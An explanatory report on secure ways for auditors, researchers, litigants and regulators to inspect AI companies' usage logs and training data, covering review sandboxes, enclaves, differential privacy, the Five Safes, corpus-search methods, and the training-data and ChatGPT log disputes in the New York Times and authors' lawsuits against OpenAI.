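# How outside parties can inspect AI usage logs and training data securely

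## Who wants to inspect AI data, and the main ways of letting them

Outsiders ask to see two kinds of data held by companies that build AI systems. Usage logs, which some researchers call deployment data, record what people or software agents sent to an AI system and what it answered or did. A training corpus is the text, images or other material a company used to train a model. Both contain personal information and trade secrets, so the company that holds them (the host) seldom gives a plain copy to the outside party that wants to examine them (the inspector). Instead, the host offers more limited access, such as viewing the data in a locked room, a sample with names removed or a table of statistics.

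### What the data contain

A log entry might record that at 14:07 on 3 March, account 48213 pasted in a letter from a landlord, asked how to fight an eviction, and mentioned a daughter's asthma and the school she attends. The entry would also include the model's version number, its full answer, and a code showing that an automatic filter found nothing to block. Logs of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, are longer. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers put to work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. The researchers' records contained the agent's transcripts, its tools' responses, screenshots and the centre's tickets.

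A training corpus is a poorly sorted collection of documents. For example, one stretch might contain a recipe page with its web address and the date a crawler copied it, followed by the third chapter of a novel still in copyright and a forum post in which a man gives his full name and describes his divorce. The host also keeps records of how it built the corpus, including which sources it used, what it filtered out, and how it handled duplicates.

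### Why hosts resist

Removing the account number from the eviction entry would do little to protect the tenant. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), people each donated several years of conversations, and the researchers concluded that the life events in them could identify a person even without a name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) showed that AI systems can infer personal characteristics from chat histories already stripped of identifying details.

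Hosts also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that full disclosure of a corpus could show competitors how a company selects its data. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). A third person told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. An outsider who has not seen the material can hardly judge whether the secrecy is justified.

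Copyright gives companies another reason to restrict access, mainly to training corpora. A corpus records what the company copied, so a rights holder who finds an unlicensed book in it has evidence for a lawsuit. Security matters more for logs. The security centre's records included live network data and detailed accounts of incidents, and a non-disclosure agreement barred the researchers from sharing them.

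### Four kinds of inspector

Auditors check a company's claims about itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have deep access to non-public information so they can verify safety and security claims at the companies with the most capable ("frontier") models. They propose four levels of assurance, from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies to a highest level where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible.

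Much of the debate in the autumn of 2026 was about auditors who work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all frontier companies to admit evaluators who keep full editorial control and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Apollo Research, a firm that does this work, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise while the company is already using it internally, and reveal little about how well the company monitors that use. Auditors need internal logs to assess either. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level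 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Researchers want to learn something general, such as what people use chatbots for or why a model behaves as it does. Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). One explained that a worrying behaviour is hard to interpret without the training data, because the model may have picked it up directly from the data or generalised to it from something else. For questions about usage, a fair sample is normally enough, and researchers don't need to know who the users are.

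A litigant has to prove particular facts, for instance that a certain book is in the training data or that a chatbot reproduced a certain article. Averages over the data are rarely enough, so the litigant must find the specific document, on the premises of an opposing company that doesn't want it found. The litigant usually works under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it.

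Regulators must establish whether a company obeyed the law, and they often have the legal power to demand records. Writing on secure access tends to leave them out. For example, the paper on third-party access by RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excludes regulators and law enforcement.

### Six arrangements

A review sandbox is a computer that the host controls, usually offline, on which an inspector may search the data but not copy it out. The inspector reads real documents and leaves with notes, which the host may limit or check. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and audit trails of every file opened as safeguards that other industries use for this kind of review. The host still relies on the inspector's discretion. The inspector also has to trust that the host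 loaded all the data and that nobody is studying the audit trail to learn what the inspector is looking for.

In a data clean room, two or more parties combine data in a controlled system that releases only approved results. A newspaper might supply its archive and an AI company its logs, and software would count the answers that repeat long passages from the newspaper's articles. Neither side reads the other's files, but both depend on whoever runs the room and approves the results. Companies can also use clean rooms with their own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists them, along with graded permissions and monitored, time-limited sessions, as compromises between granting access and refusing it.

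A secure research environment is a permanent facility where approved researchers work on detailed individual records, normally without names. Statistics offices and health services have run them for years. Nothing leaves until staff have checked each table or chart for anything that could expose a person, a step called output checking. The arrangement depends on the researchers' conduct and the checkers' skill, and it is expensive to run because staff must check every new result.

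A secure enclave lets an inspector analyse data without direct access to it. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The inspector submits a program, the enclave runs it on the host's records, and only the agreed output comes back. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that lets both sides confirm which code is running. They must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program, because a careless or malicious program could output the records themselves. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) classes enclaves among the tools for "input privacy", which *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) defines as processing information without gaining readable access to it. Charnock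 and colleagues note that these tools need to become more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

Differentially private statistics give the inspector numbers but no records. The host adds enough random noise to set a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Anyone may then see the figures. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) criticize most privacy methods in *Not fit for Purpose*, but they credit this one with strong guarantees against re-identification, which means working out who a person in the data is. The weakness for an inspector is that the host does the counting, on records only the host has seen. The noise will also hide a single serious incident, just as it hides any one person.

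A de-identified copy is a set of the actual records with names and other identifying details removed or masked. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), researchers received de-identified ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from a commercial data provider, restricted access to their own team and reported only aggregate results. They could read the conversations at length, which would be impossible with a table of statistics. But once the data have left the host, protection depends on how well they were masked and whether the recipient keeps its promises. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem: once someone holds the information, misuse can be punished legally or socially but no longer prevented by technical means. Culnane and colleagues write that no masking technique has reliably protected individual records that were still detailed enough to be useful.

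### Structured access

These approaches share the idea of structured access, in which a company gives outsiders graded, controlled use of something instead of either publishing it or refusing access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed the idea for AI models, not for data. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers while approved users sent it requests. Shevlane argues that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Publishing part of the file would not work as well, because no amount of know-how is enough for the good uses of a technology but too little for all the bad ones.

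Shevlane thinks facts are different. A hospital, for example, can release some facts about a patient and withhold others. Structured transparency is the closer model for that kind of control. Trask and colleagues describe it as enforcing rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Their example is a sniffer dog, whose handler learns whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about the contents. Usage logs fit this description well, while a training corpus fits only partly. Whether the corpus contains a given novel is a fact, but a rival with the whole corpus could train a model on it.

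Bucknall and Trager apply structured access to outside research and ask what minimum access each kind of study needs. For training data, they describe a range from the entire dataset down to a few facts about it. A middle option lets researchers make a limited number of queries to check whether a given string of text is in the dataset. A novelist could use such queries to look for passages from their own books without reading anyone else's work.

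In a taxonomy written for outside tests of dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things that had all been called "access". Model access ranges from sending prompts to examining the model's internal computations. Model information is what the company discloses about the system. The third is the time evaluators have to do their work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

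Charnock and colleagues describe four types of information: model information, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. Training data come under model information, which is divided into tiers. At the minimal tier, the company names the topics and sources it excluded and the hazardous topics it included. At the next tier, it gives the proportion of hazardous material. At the comprehensive tier, it describes what the corpus contains and how it was assembled, and allows "controlled querying of datasets". They found no frontier company that appeared to have gone past the minimal tier. None of the four types covers usage logs. That makes sense for tests before release, since a model without public users has few logs to show, but it means the most developed vocabulary for access omits one of the two kinds of data that inspectors now ask for.

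Researchers disagree about whether more of one kind of access can make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues think it cannot. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested a related question on simulated audits. They varied the auditor's computing power, access to the model's internals, and "data", meaning the number of queries to the model rather than stored records. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when the auditor was estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in false responses. So the answer depends on what the auditor has to establish, at least for models. Goyal and colleagues suggest testing logs as a further resource but did not do so themselves.

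### The Five Safes

Statistics offices faced the problem of confidential records long before AI companies did. In 2003 the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics needed a way to describe its secure laboratory for research data, and the result became the Five Safes. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, present it as a set of questions, which carry over to AI data with little change:

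- Safe projects: is this an acceptable purpose, in law and in ethics?
- Safe people: will these inspectors keep to the rules?
- Safe settings: does the room or computer system prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: how much could the records themselves reveal about a person?
- Safe outputs: could the results that leave give someone away?

Under the Five Safes framework, the host answers five questions separately and then judges the answers together, because strong protection in one area can make up for weak protection in another. The host can't control who reads a table on a public website or why, so the numbers themselves must be safe to publish. In a review sandbox, the documents may be almost raw, so the host protects them by securing the setting and choosing who may visit. Secure research environments across the UK have adopted the framework, and the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’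 Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) describes how it shaped a platform for analysing patient records.

Culnane and colleagues think the Five Safes framework gives false comfort because it has no objective standard of safety, treats risk as fixed at the moment of assessment, and does not favour strong technical measures such as cryptography over a signed promise. They especially doubt the "safe people" criterion. Security agencies vet their staff at great expense and some still betray them, and an ordinary breach may happen just because someone is curious about a neighbour and unlikely to be caught. Desai and colleagues had already conceded some of this, describing safety in their scheme as "a measure, not a state" and the scoring as subjective. On those terms, the Five Safes are useful for comparing two arrangements but provide very little evidence that either one protects anybody.

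The five questions all guard against a careless or prying inspector, not against a host that withholds records. That was reasonable for a statistics office opening its own surveys to academics, but it is less reasonable for a company whose conduct is being inspected.

Anyone designing an arrangement for AI data therefore has to answer two questions. The first is whether anyone can re-identify the people in the data, either from the records on the screen or from the results that leave. The second is whether the inspector can tell if the data are complete, meaning all the relevant records or a fair sample of them. Trask and colleagues have a near equivalent of each. "Output privacy" means that the recipient of a result cannot work back to the information behind it, and "input verification" means that the recipient can check where that information came from. They observe that privacy and verification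 are in tension, and here the conflict is direct, since the obvious way to check for missing records is to look through the raw ones. Checking the source also does not show that the data are complete, because a company can leave its worst day out of a genuine, signed extract from its logs.

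## Training data in a locked room: the copyright suits

Authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their books need to find the books in its training data, and what they find can decide a case. Two lawyers at Sterne Kessler, a US law firm, say that access to the training data in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* let the court see copied work and find infringement without a trial.

OpenAI first faced such a search in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors brought in California. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on an inspection protocol, and a magistrate judge adopted it, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view its training data.

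### The rules of the room

Under the protocol, the authors' representatives would work in a review sandbox at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet or network access, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Visitors also had to show identification, sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their electronics outside, according to Futurism. They could take notes but not copy any of the data.

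Ten days later, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the same kind of arrangement for The New York Times, the Daily News and several other papers, which are also suing OpenAI. The court's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) describes how each rule works.

OpenAI keeps the data on a host computer, organised as it would be in ordinary business, and gives the inspectors a laptop that connects to that computer but not to any unauthorised one. A README file lists the datasets and explains their format and how to search them. Inspectors can use the room from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days if they give five days' notice. Because a search can run for days, OpenAI must make a reasonable effort to keep the data available to the inspectors' programs around the clock. Inspectors who want to use their own software must supply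 a licensed copy a week ahead, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse it.

Only people cleared for material marked "attorneys' eyes only" may enter, which ordinarily excludes the opposing company's own staff. Each inspector signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the plaintiffs give OpenAI the inspector's name five business days before the first visit. Inspectors show government photo identification and sign in and out every day. OpenAI may watch them from outside the room, but only to check that nobody is recording or copying. It must also provide a nearby room with internet access where it does not watch them.

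The inspectors type notes on a separate computer. They may write down file names and statistics, such as the number of hits or a match score, but no training text. They may not encrypt the notes. At the end of the day, they copy the notes onto their own device while OpenAI supervises.

To take out a passage of the data itself, an inspector saves it in a folder called "Print Request", along with the file name and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to send the lawyers a stamped electronic copy or to object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If the two sides can't agree, the plaintiffs may go to the judge. As a side effect, OpenAI learns which passages the plaintiffs consider worth using.

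Most of this comes from source-code review, in which litigants in software cases read an opponent's program. Sterne Kessler's lawyers note that source-code review also uses a restricted list of readers, a standalone computer in a secure room and printing requests. The New York order retains a term from the older template in a clause that requires OpenAI to install requested software on the "Source Code Computers", which are mentioned nowhere else in the order.

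Other litigants then borrowed the training-data version. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by another group of authors, the parties proposed a very similar protocol in February 2025. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection Protocol* (2025) also covers source code and lists the Python packages that Anthropic must install. Under it, inspectors may write a script that fills the print folder automatically, and the parties may agree to send some data off-site. In a suit by record companies against the music generator Udio, the inspectors could use Audible Magic, a program that identifies recordings.

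The New York order has no step for masking personal details. If a man described his divorce in a forum post under his full name, the inspectors can see all of it, and his privacy depends on whether they follow the court's rules. This is probably tolerable when the inspectors are a few lawyers and experts who are looking for newspaper articles and risk a judge's sanctions if they break the rules.

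A bigger weakness is that the data in the room may be incomplete. OpenAI chooses what to load, and it promised only the pretraining data that it "locates after a reasonable search". The plaintiffs may ask for a missing dataset, but only if they know it exists. For example, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had removed two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, a year before any author sued over its training on books. It said it had since recovered the versions used for GPT-3. Outsiders knew to ask about these collections because OpenAI had named them in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. It has published much less about the data behind its later models.

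### What happened in the New York sandbox

The newspapers did not want to search the training data themselves. In February 2024 The Times asked OpenAI for documents showing which Times articles were in the data. At a hearing on 12 September, OpenAI's lawyer replied that the company did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time, according to the transcript quoted in a later motion by the newspapers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI proposed the controlled room instead. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, questioned why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to search, but ordered OpenAI to set up the room.

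The inspection began in October and went badly. In a joint letter to the judge on 1 November, the News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and many hours without access to the data. They complained that OpenAI had refused or delayed some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. After 27 person-days in the sandbox, their lawyers and experts had found millions of the plaintiffs' works but did not know how many more the data contained.

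OpenAI disputed nearly all of this in its half of the letter, including the word "sandbox". It said it had arranged several hundred terabytes of text in a storage system for the plaintiffs' exclusive use, built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware) to search the text, and installed hundreds of tools. It wrote that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly and that the newspapers' consultants had apparently caused the trouble themselves by overwhelming the file system with malformed searches. The disruptions stopped, it said, once the consultants managed the machine's resources better. OpenAI also complained of requests for irrelevant software, including tools for maps and audio, and some programs that did not exist.

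Both accounts could be largely true. The consultants were learning to use a system that held an enormous amount of data, and only people working for the other side could repair it.

That dependence soon caused a worse problem. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines set aside for them, according to a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. Karpan (*NYT To OpenAI*, 2024) put the loss at a week's worth of results. The newspapers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but argued that it showed OpenAI was better placed to search its own data.

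OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. Sensi's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)* quotes the company's lawyers, who wrote that the plaintiffs had requested a configuration change, which removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant only as a temporary cache. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* adds that no actual data was lost and that The Times only needed to rerun its searches.

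The training data survived, so the dispute is about a week of work. But even by OpenAI's account, the inspectors' results sat on a disk that the host's engineers could alter, and the protocol barred the inspectors from keeping a full backup elsewhere. They could take notes out each evening, but needed a print request to take out results that contained training text. A separate drive for results, which the host could not touch without written consent, would have been a simple precaution.

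After the erasure, the newspapers spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

### Did OpenAI already have the tools?

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during evidence-gathering. Most of the motion is about ChatGPT conversations, but part of it is about the September 2024 statement. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI could already search its training data for their articles, and had done so.

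The allegation concerns Project Giraffe, an internal effort that OpenAI describes as a way to develop limits on its language models, according to a news report quoted on a copyright blog by Currier. The newspapers say that work begun in May 2022 led to a filter that could stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text. They say that, to build it, OpenAI made tools to search the training datasets for the plaintiffs' content, and that staff then narrowed the results to the Times articles a model was likely to repeat.

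The newspapers base this on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee. They questioned him a second time in April 2026, after Judge Wang found him poorly prepared for the first session. The public copy of the motion blacks out most of what he said, so readers have to rely mainly on the plaintiffs' lawyers' description of it.

OpenAI had answered parts of this earlier. In February 2025 it said that the Giraffe tool the newspapers had identified did not work in a way that matched their request. In March it wrote that it had no existing tool that could search for "News Plaintiffs' intellectual property". It handed over some of the Giraffe datasets in June. In its August 2026 reply to the motion, it accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case". MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*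 (2026) reports that OpenAI also cited the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on producing evidence. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the motion relied on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company building a filter needs to find articles that a model might reproduce, and it can miss many others. The newspapers wanted to find every copy of every work they were suing over, nearly 20 million at the time by OpenAI's count. OpenAI may therefore have had a decent tool for building a filter but no efficient one for the newspapers' search. If the newspapers' account of Giraffe is right, though, OpenAI should have told the judge about it before she decided whether the company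 or the plaintiffs would do the search, because even partial results would have saved the inspectors weeks.

According to the same motion, the newspapers had spent months demanding a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations when OpenAI told them, in May 2026, that the set had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. The newspapers called this either a mistake or concealment. They had been able to open the files for a year without knowing what they were, so access was of little use without a proper description of the data.

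### Searching a corpus for a known work

Source-code review depends on an expert being able to read the important parts. Sterne Kessler's lawyers compare the about 100 million lines of code in Facebook's app with the 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Nobody can read that many tokens, so the inspector has to rely on a program.

The size of the data is the first obstacle. A program that reads one gigabyte a second needs about three and a half days to get through 300 terabytes. If it started again for each of 20 million articles, it would take some 190,000 years. A competent search therefore looks for all the articles in a single pass, or uses an index that lets the program jump straight to a phrase. But somebody has to build the index, and it can take up as much storage as the text. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* searched one OpenAI dataset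 for a single work and gave up because the search was going to take more than six hours.

Companies often store training data as tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or fragment. The same word can have different numbers depending on whether a space comes before it, so an inspector who converts a sentence into numbers and searches for that exact sequence may miss it. Converting the corpus back into text is safer, but it takes time and requires the right conversion table. Titles, bylines and web addresses may also be missing, so that only the wording can identify an article.

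The wording of a news story can also vary between copies in the training data. For pretraining, OpenAI used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of billions of web pages, and datasets that OpenAI built from other websites, according to its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). A story in such a collection might appear as first published, again with a correction, and a third time on another paper's site under a new headline.

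Exact matching looks for identical text. The strictest version computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole document, and compares codes. This is very fast, but changing one comma produces a different hash. A looser version looks for any shared run of, say, thirty words. It finds copies that differ elsewhere but misses those in which somebody has changed a word in every sentence. Searching for shorter runs catches more of these altered copies but also matches stock phrases that appear in thousands of unrelated stories.

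Fuzzy matching measures how similar two texts are. One common method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of a few words and compares the two sets, A and B:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The result is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. For example, the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge" has eight three-word sequences. Changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" alters three of them, so the two versions share five of eleven distinct sequences, and J is about 0.45. In a thousand-word article, the same change would leave J above 0.99.

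Comparing every article with every document this way would be far too slow, so engineers use a shortcut called MinHash. The program uses a scrambling function to turn each sequence in a document into a number, then keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J. Repeating this with 200 different scrambling functions produces a list of 200 numbers for each document, and the share of positions where two lists match is a good estimate of J.

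This works for near-duplicates but not for excerpts. A page that quotes three paragraphs of a long article has a low J, even though every quoted word is a copy. For excerpts, it is better to divide the number of shared sequences by the number in the article alone, which gives the fraction of the article that the page contains.

With any search method, someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. The total depends on that choice and on whether the searcher counts works or hits. According to the letter of November 2024, the newspapers had found millions of "works", while OpenAI wrote of "millions of hits". If fifty websites carried the same story, a program could report fifty hits for one work.

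### Who should run the search

When inspectors run the search themselves, they choose the method and the threshold, and they want to find something. In the New York case, running the search meant paying for experts and flights to San Francisco, and spending weeks learning a system that the host's engineers already understood.

A search by the host takes less work, since the host knows how its files are organised and has the computing power. But the host benefits if the search misses something, and the inspector has to reveal what it is looking for. Revealing this was a minor problem for the newspapers, which had already given OpenAI the full text of their articles, but it would be a serious one for an auditor checking for hazardous material, because the host could remove whatever it was asked to find.

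In October 2024 OpenAI offered to take over some of the more precisely defined searches, and complained that the newspapers never sent the details it needed. The newspapers wanted broader disclosure, with the judge ordering OpenAI to identify and admit which of their works had trained each of eight families of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that their formal requests came to almost 500 million separate questions. In its September 2026 brief, it acknowledged that some of the web pages in its training data contained news articles, but still wrote of its "alleged use" of the plaintiffs' works. The publishers were asserting 10.8 million works by November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that they were waiting for a ruling.

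A court can avoid both kinds of search on the host's machines by ordering the host to hand over a copy. The judge in *Tremblay* did this in late January 2025, four months after the parties agreed on the locked room. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), an account by the law firm Debevoise, says the plaintiffs wanted all of "English Colang", a dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, and warned that the full set would end up on a less secure system. The plaintiffs replied that the long documents would not reveal every infringement. A length cut-off misses short stories, excerpts and any novel that the dataset stores in pieces. The judge ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original format, and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal.

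With their own copy, the authors could search as often as they liked without requesting software or losing results to somebody else's engineers. OpenAI lost the protection of the locked room and had to rely on the authors' lawyers to keep a valuable dataset safe from hackers. That was reasonable for one dataset but would be much harder to justify for hundreds of terabytes. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another authors' suit, the court refused to order Meta to produce the raw data because it was much larger than the datasets Meta had used.

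Sterne Kessler's lawyers suggest that the host could produce an index or a list of hashes for the plaintiff to compare with its own works. Neither side would have to read or move the corpus. Hashes of whole documents would miss every altered copy, so the list would need to cover short passages. The plaintiff would also have to trust that the host had made the list from the entire corpus.

For most inspections, it is probably best for the host to run the search, using a method both sides have agreed on, while the inspector keeps enough access to test it. Suppose the newspapers had found 1,000 of their articles by hand before OpenAI ran its search. If the search returned 900 of them, it would have missed 10% of the known articles. The miss rate for all their articles in the data would probably be higher, since articles found by hand tend to be the easy ones to find. The test also works only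 on datasets that the host has put in the room. A cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the corpus made at the time of training, could make it harder for the host to leave a dataset out later.

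## The order to hand 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news publishers

The newspapers suing OpenAI also complained that ChatGPT gave users passages from their articles, either memorized during training or retrieved from the web. Any proof would be in the usage logs, which contain the private questions of people who have no part in the lawsuit.

In May 2024 the newspapers asked to inspect the logs that related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search them. OpenAI (2025) later told the court that it compresses old conversations for storage, leaving only a few details visible, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of them. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample.

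### Chats that users had deleted

A sample can include only logs that the host has kept. In January 2025 the newspapers asked Wang, the magistrate judge, to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. She refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted (Wang, 2025, *Order*). OpenAI answered that it had to consider its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws" around the world.

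By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily, and the newspapers had given Wang figures suggesting that a significant number of conversations had been deleted. On 13 May 2025, she ordered the company to keep and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, then appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge on the case. Both refused. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably would, but people also delete chats for many other reasons, and the order covered those chats too. OpenAI has since said it fought the demand and restored users'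 control over their chats.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

A week after the preservation order, the newspapers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. In July the newspapers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI objected that every additional record would take more computing and engineering work. The newspapers eventually accepted 20 million, but they say they did so only as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

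OpenAI had already given the newspapers a list of conversations with basic details but no text. In August the newspapers picked nearly 20 million from this list. This was sensible because they chose the sample themselves and could later check the delivery against their selection. But they could not use it to find conversations that OpenAI had left off the list or no longer had.

The sample was still a tiny part of the archive. The newspapers said OpenAI had compressed "tens of billions" of consumer logs. If the archive held 20 billion, the sample would be one conversation in a thousand. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample also excluded temporary chats, deleted chats and logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

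OpenAI then began retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying the conversations. Vincent Monaco, the employee who later testified about Project Giraffe, estimated that de-identification alone would take three to four weeks.

### Whole conversations or search results

The newspapers expected to receive the whole sample, while OpenAI says it had agreed only to create a sample that could be searched. On 14 October 2025 the newspapers asked OpenAI to commit to producing all of it. OpenAI refused, and the next day they asked the court to order the company to hand it over. They said OpenAI had gone back on an agreement, but OpenAI denied that there had been one.

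At the end of October, OpenAI proposed an alternative. The parties would search the sample for keywords and for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) from the newspapers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over the conversations that matched. The newspapers would not see the text of the rest, but they could use labels from software that sorts conversations by type.

OpenAI's first argument for this was that almost none of the conversations mattered to the case. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) noted that the newspapers and their expert had estimated in July that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations contained relevant output. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations. The newspapers later claimed that 14% to 24% were relevant, citing a paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues that classed about that share of conversations as "Seeking Information". That figure is hard to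 defend, since the category would, as OpenAI replied, include someone asking how to poach an egg.

The second argument was that de-identification leaves sensitive information behind. OpenAI's tool removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove medical details, immigration status, company source code or trading strategies. In a tenant's chat about an eviction, it might remove the landlord's name but leave a mention of the daughter's asthma. A stranger would still be reading about the family's troubles, even if nobody could identify the tenant.

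OpenAI also accused The Times of a double standard. OpenAI had asked for 82,150 logs from ChatExplorer, an internal Times tool built on OpenAI's models. The Times resisted, citing the burden and the legal privilege that protects reporters' work, and Wang sided with the newspaper. OpenAI asked why the private chats of people outside the lawsuit deserved less protection than those of a company that had chosen to sue. Most ChatGPT users can't invoke a reporter's privilege, which may explain the different outcome, but their chats can be just as sensitive.

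News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations by 14 November, or within seven days of finishing de-identifying them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that the company had not explained why its users' privacy was at risk given the protective order. On 3 December she refused to reconsider. She accepted that the users' privacy interests were sincere, but considered that the reduction to a sample, the de-identification and the protective order sufficiently protected them.

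She also rejected the argument about relevance. Conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the newspapers' claims, and the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence because they showed what else people used ChatGPT for. In a footnote, she asked why OpenAI had paid to de-identify all 20 million conversations if it never intended to hand them over. Searching first and de-identifying only the matches would have been cheaper. The next day, she told OpenAI to give the same data to the authors suing it.

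OpenAI appealed again, calling the handover one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a US district court had ever ordered. Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* says Wang had rejected the proposal to hand over only search results. According to the National Law Review, Stein found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps. Stein thought the privacy interest was weaker here, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully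 keep them.

OpenAI's proposal would have protected users far better, but the newspapers would have had no good way to find out what the search had missed. They could have asked to read a random selection of the conversations that did not match, but relevant ones were so rare that they would have learned little from a small selection. To be 95% confident that the search had missed fewer than 200 relevant conversations in 20 million, they would have had to check about 300,000 and find no relevant ones. They would have needed to run their own software on the full text to check that many. The court could have let the newspapers' programs search the whole sample while restricting which conversations a person could open.

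### The comparison with Anthropic

In her first order, Wang asked why *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers in California, was not "similarly instructive". The court in that case had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million records without filtering them for relevance.

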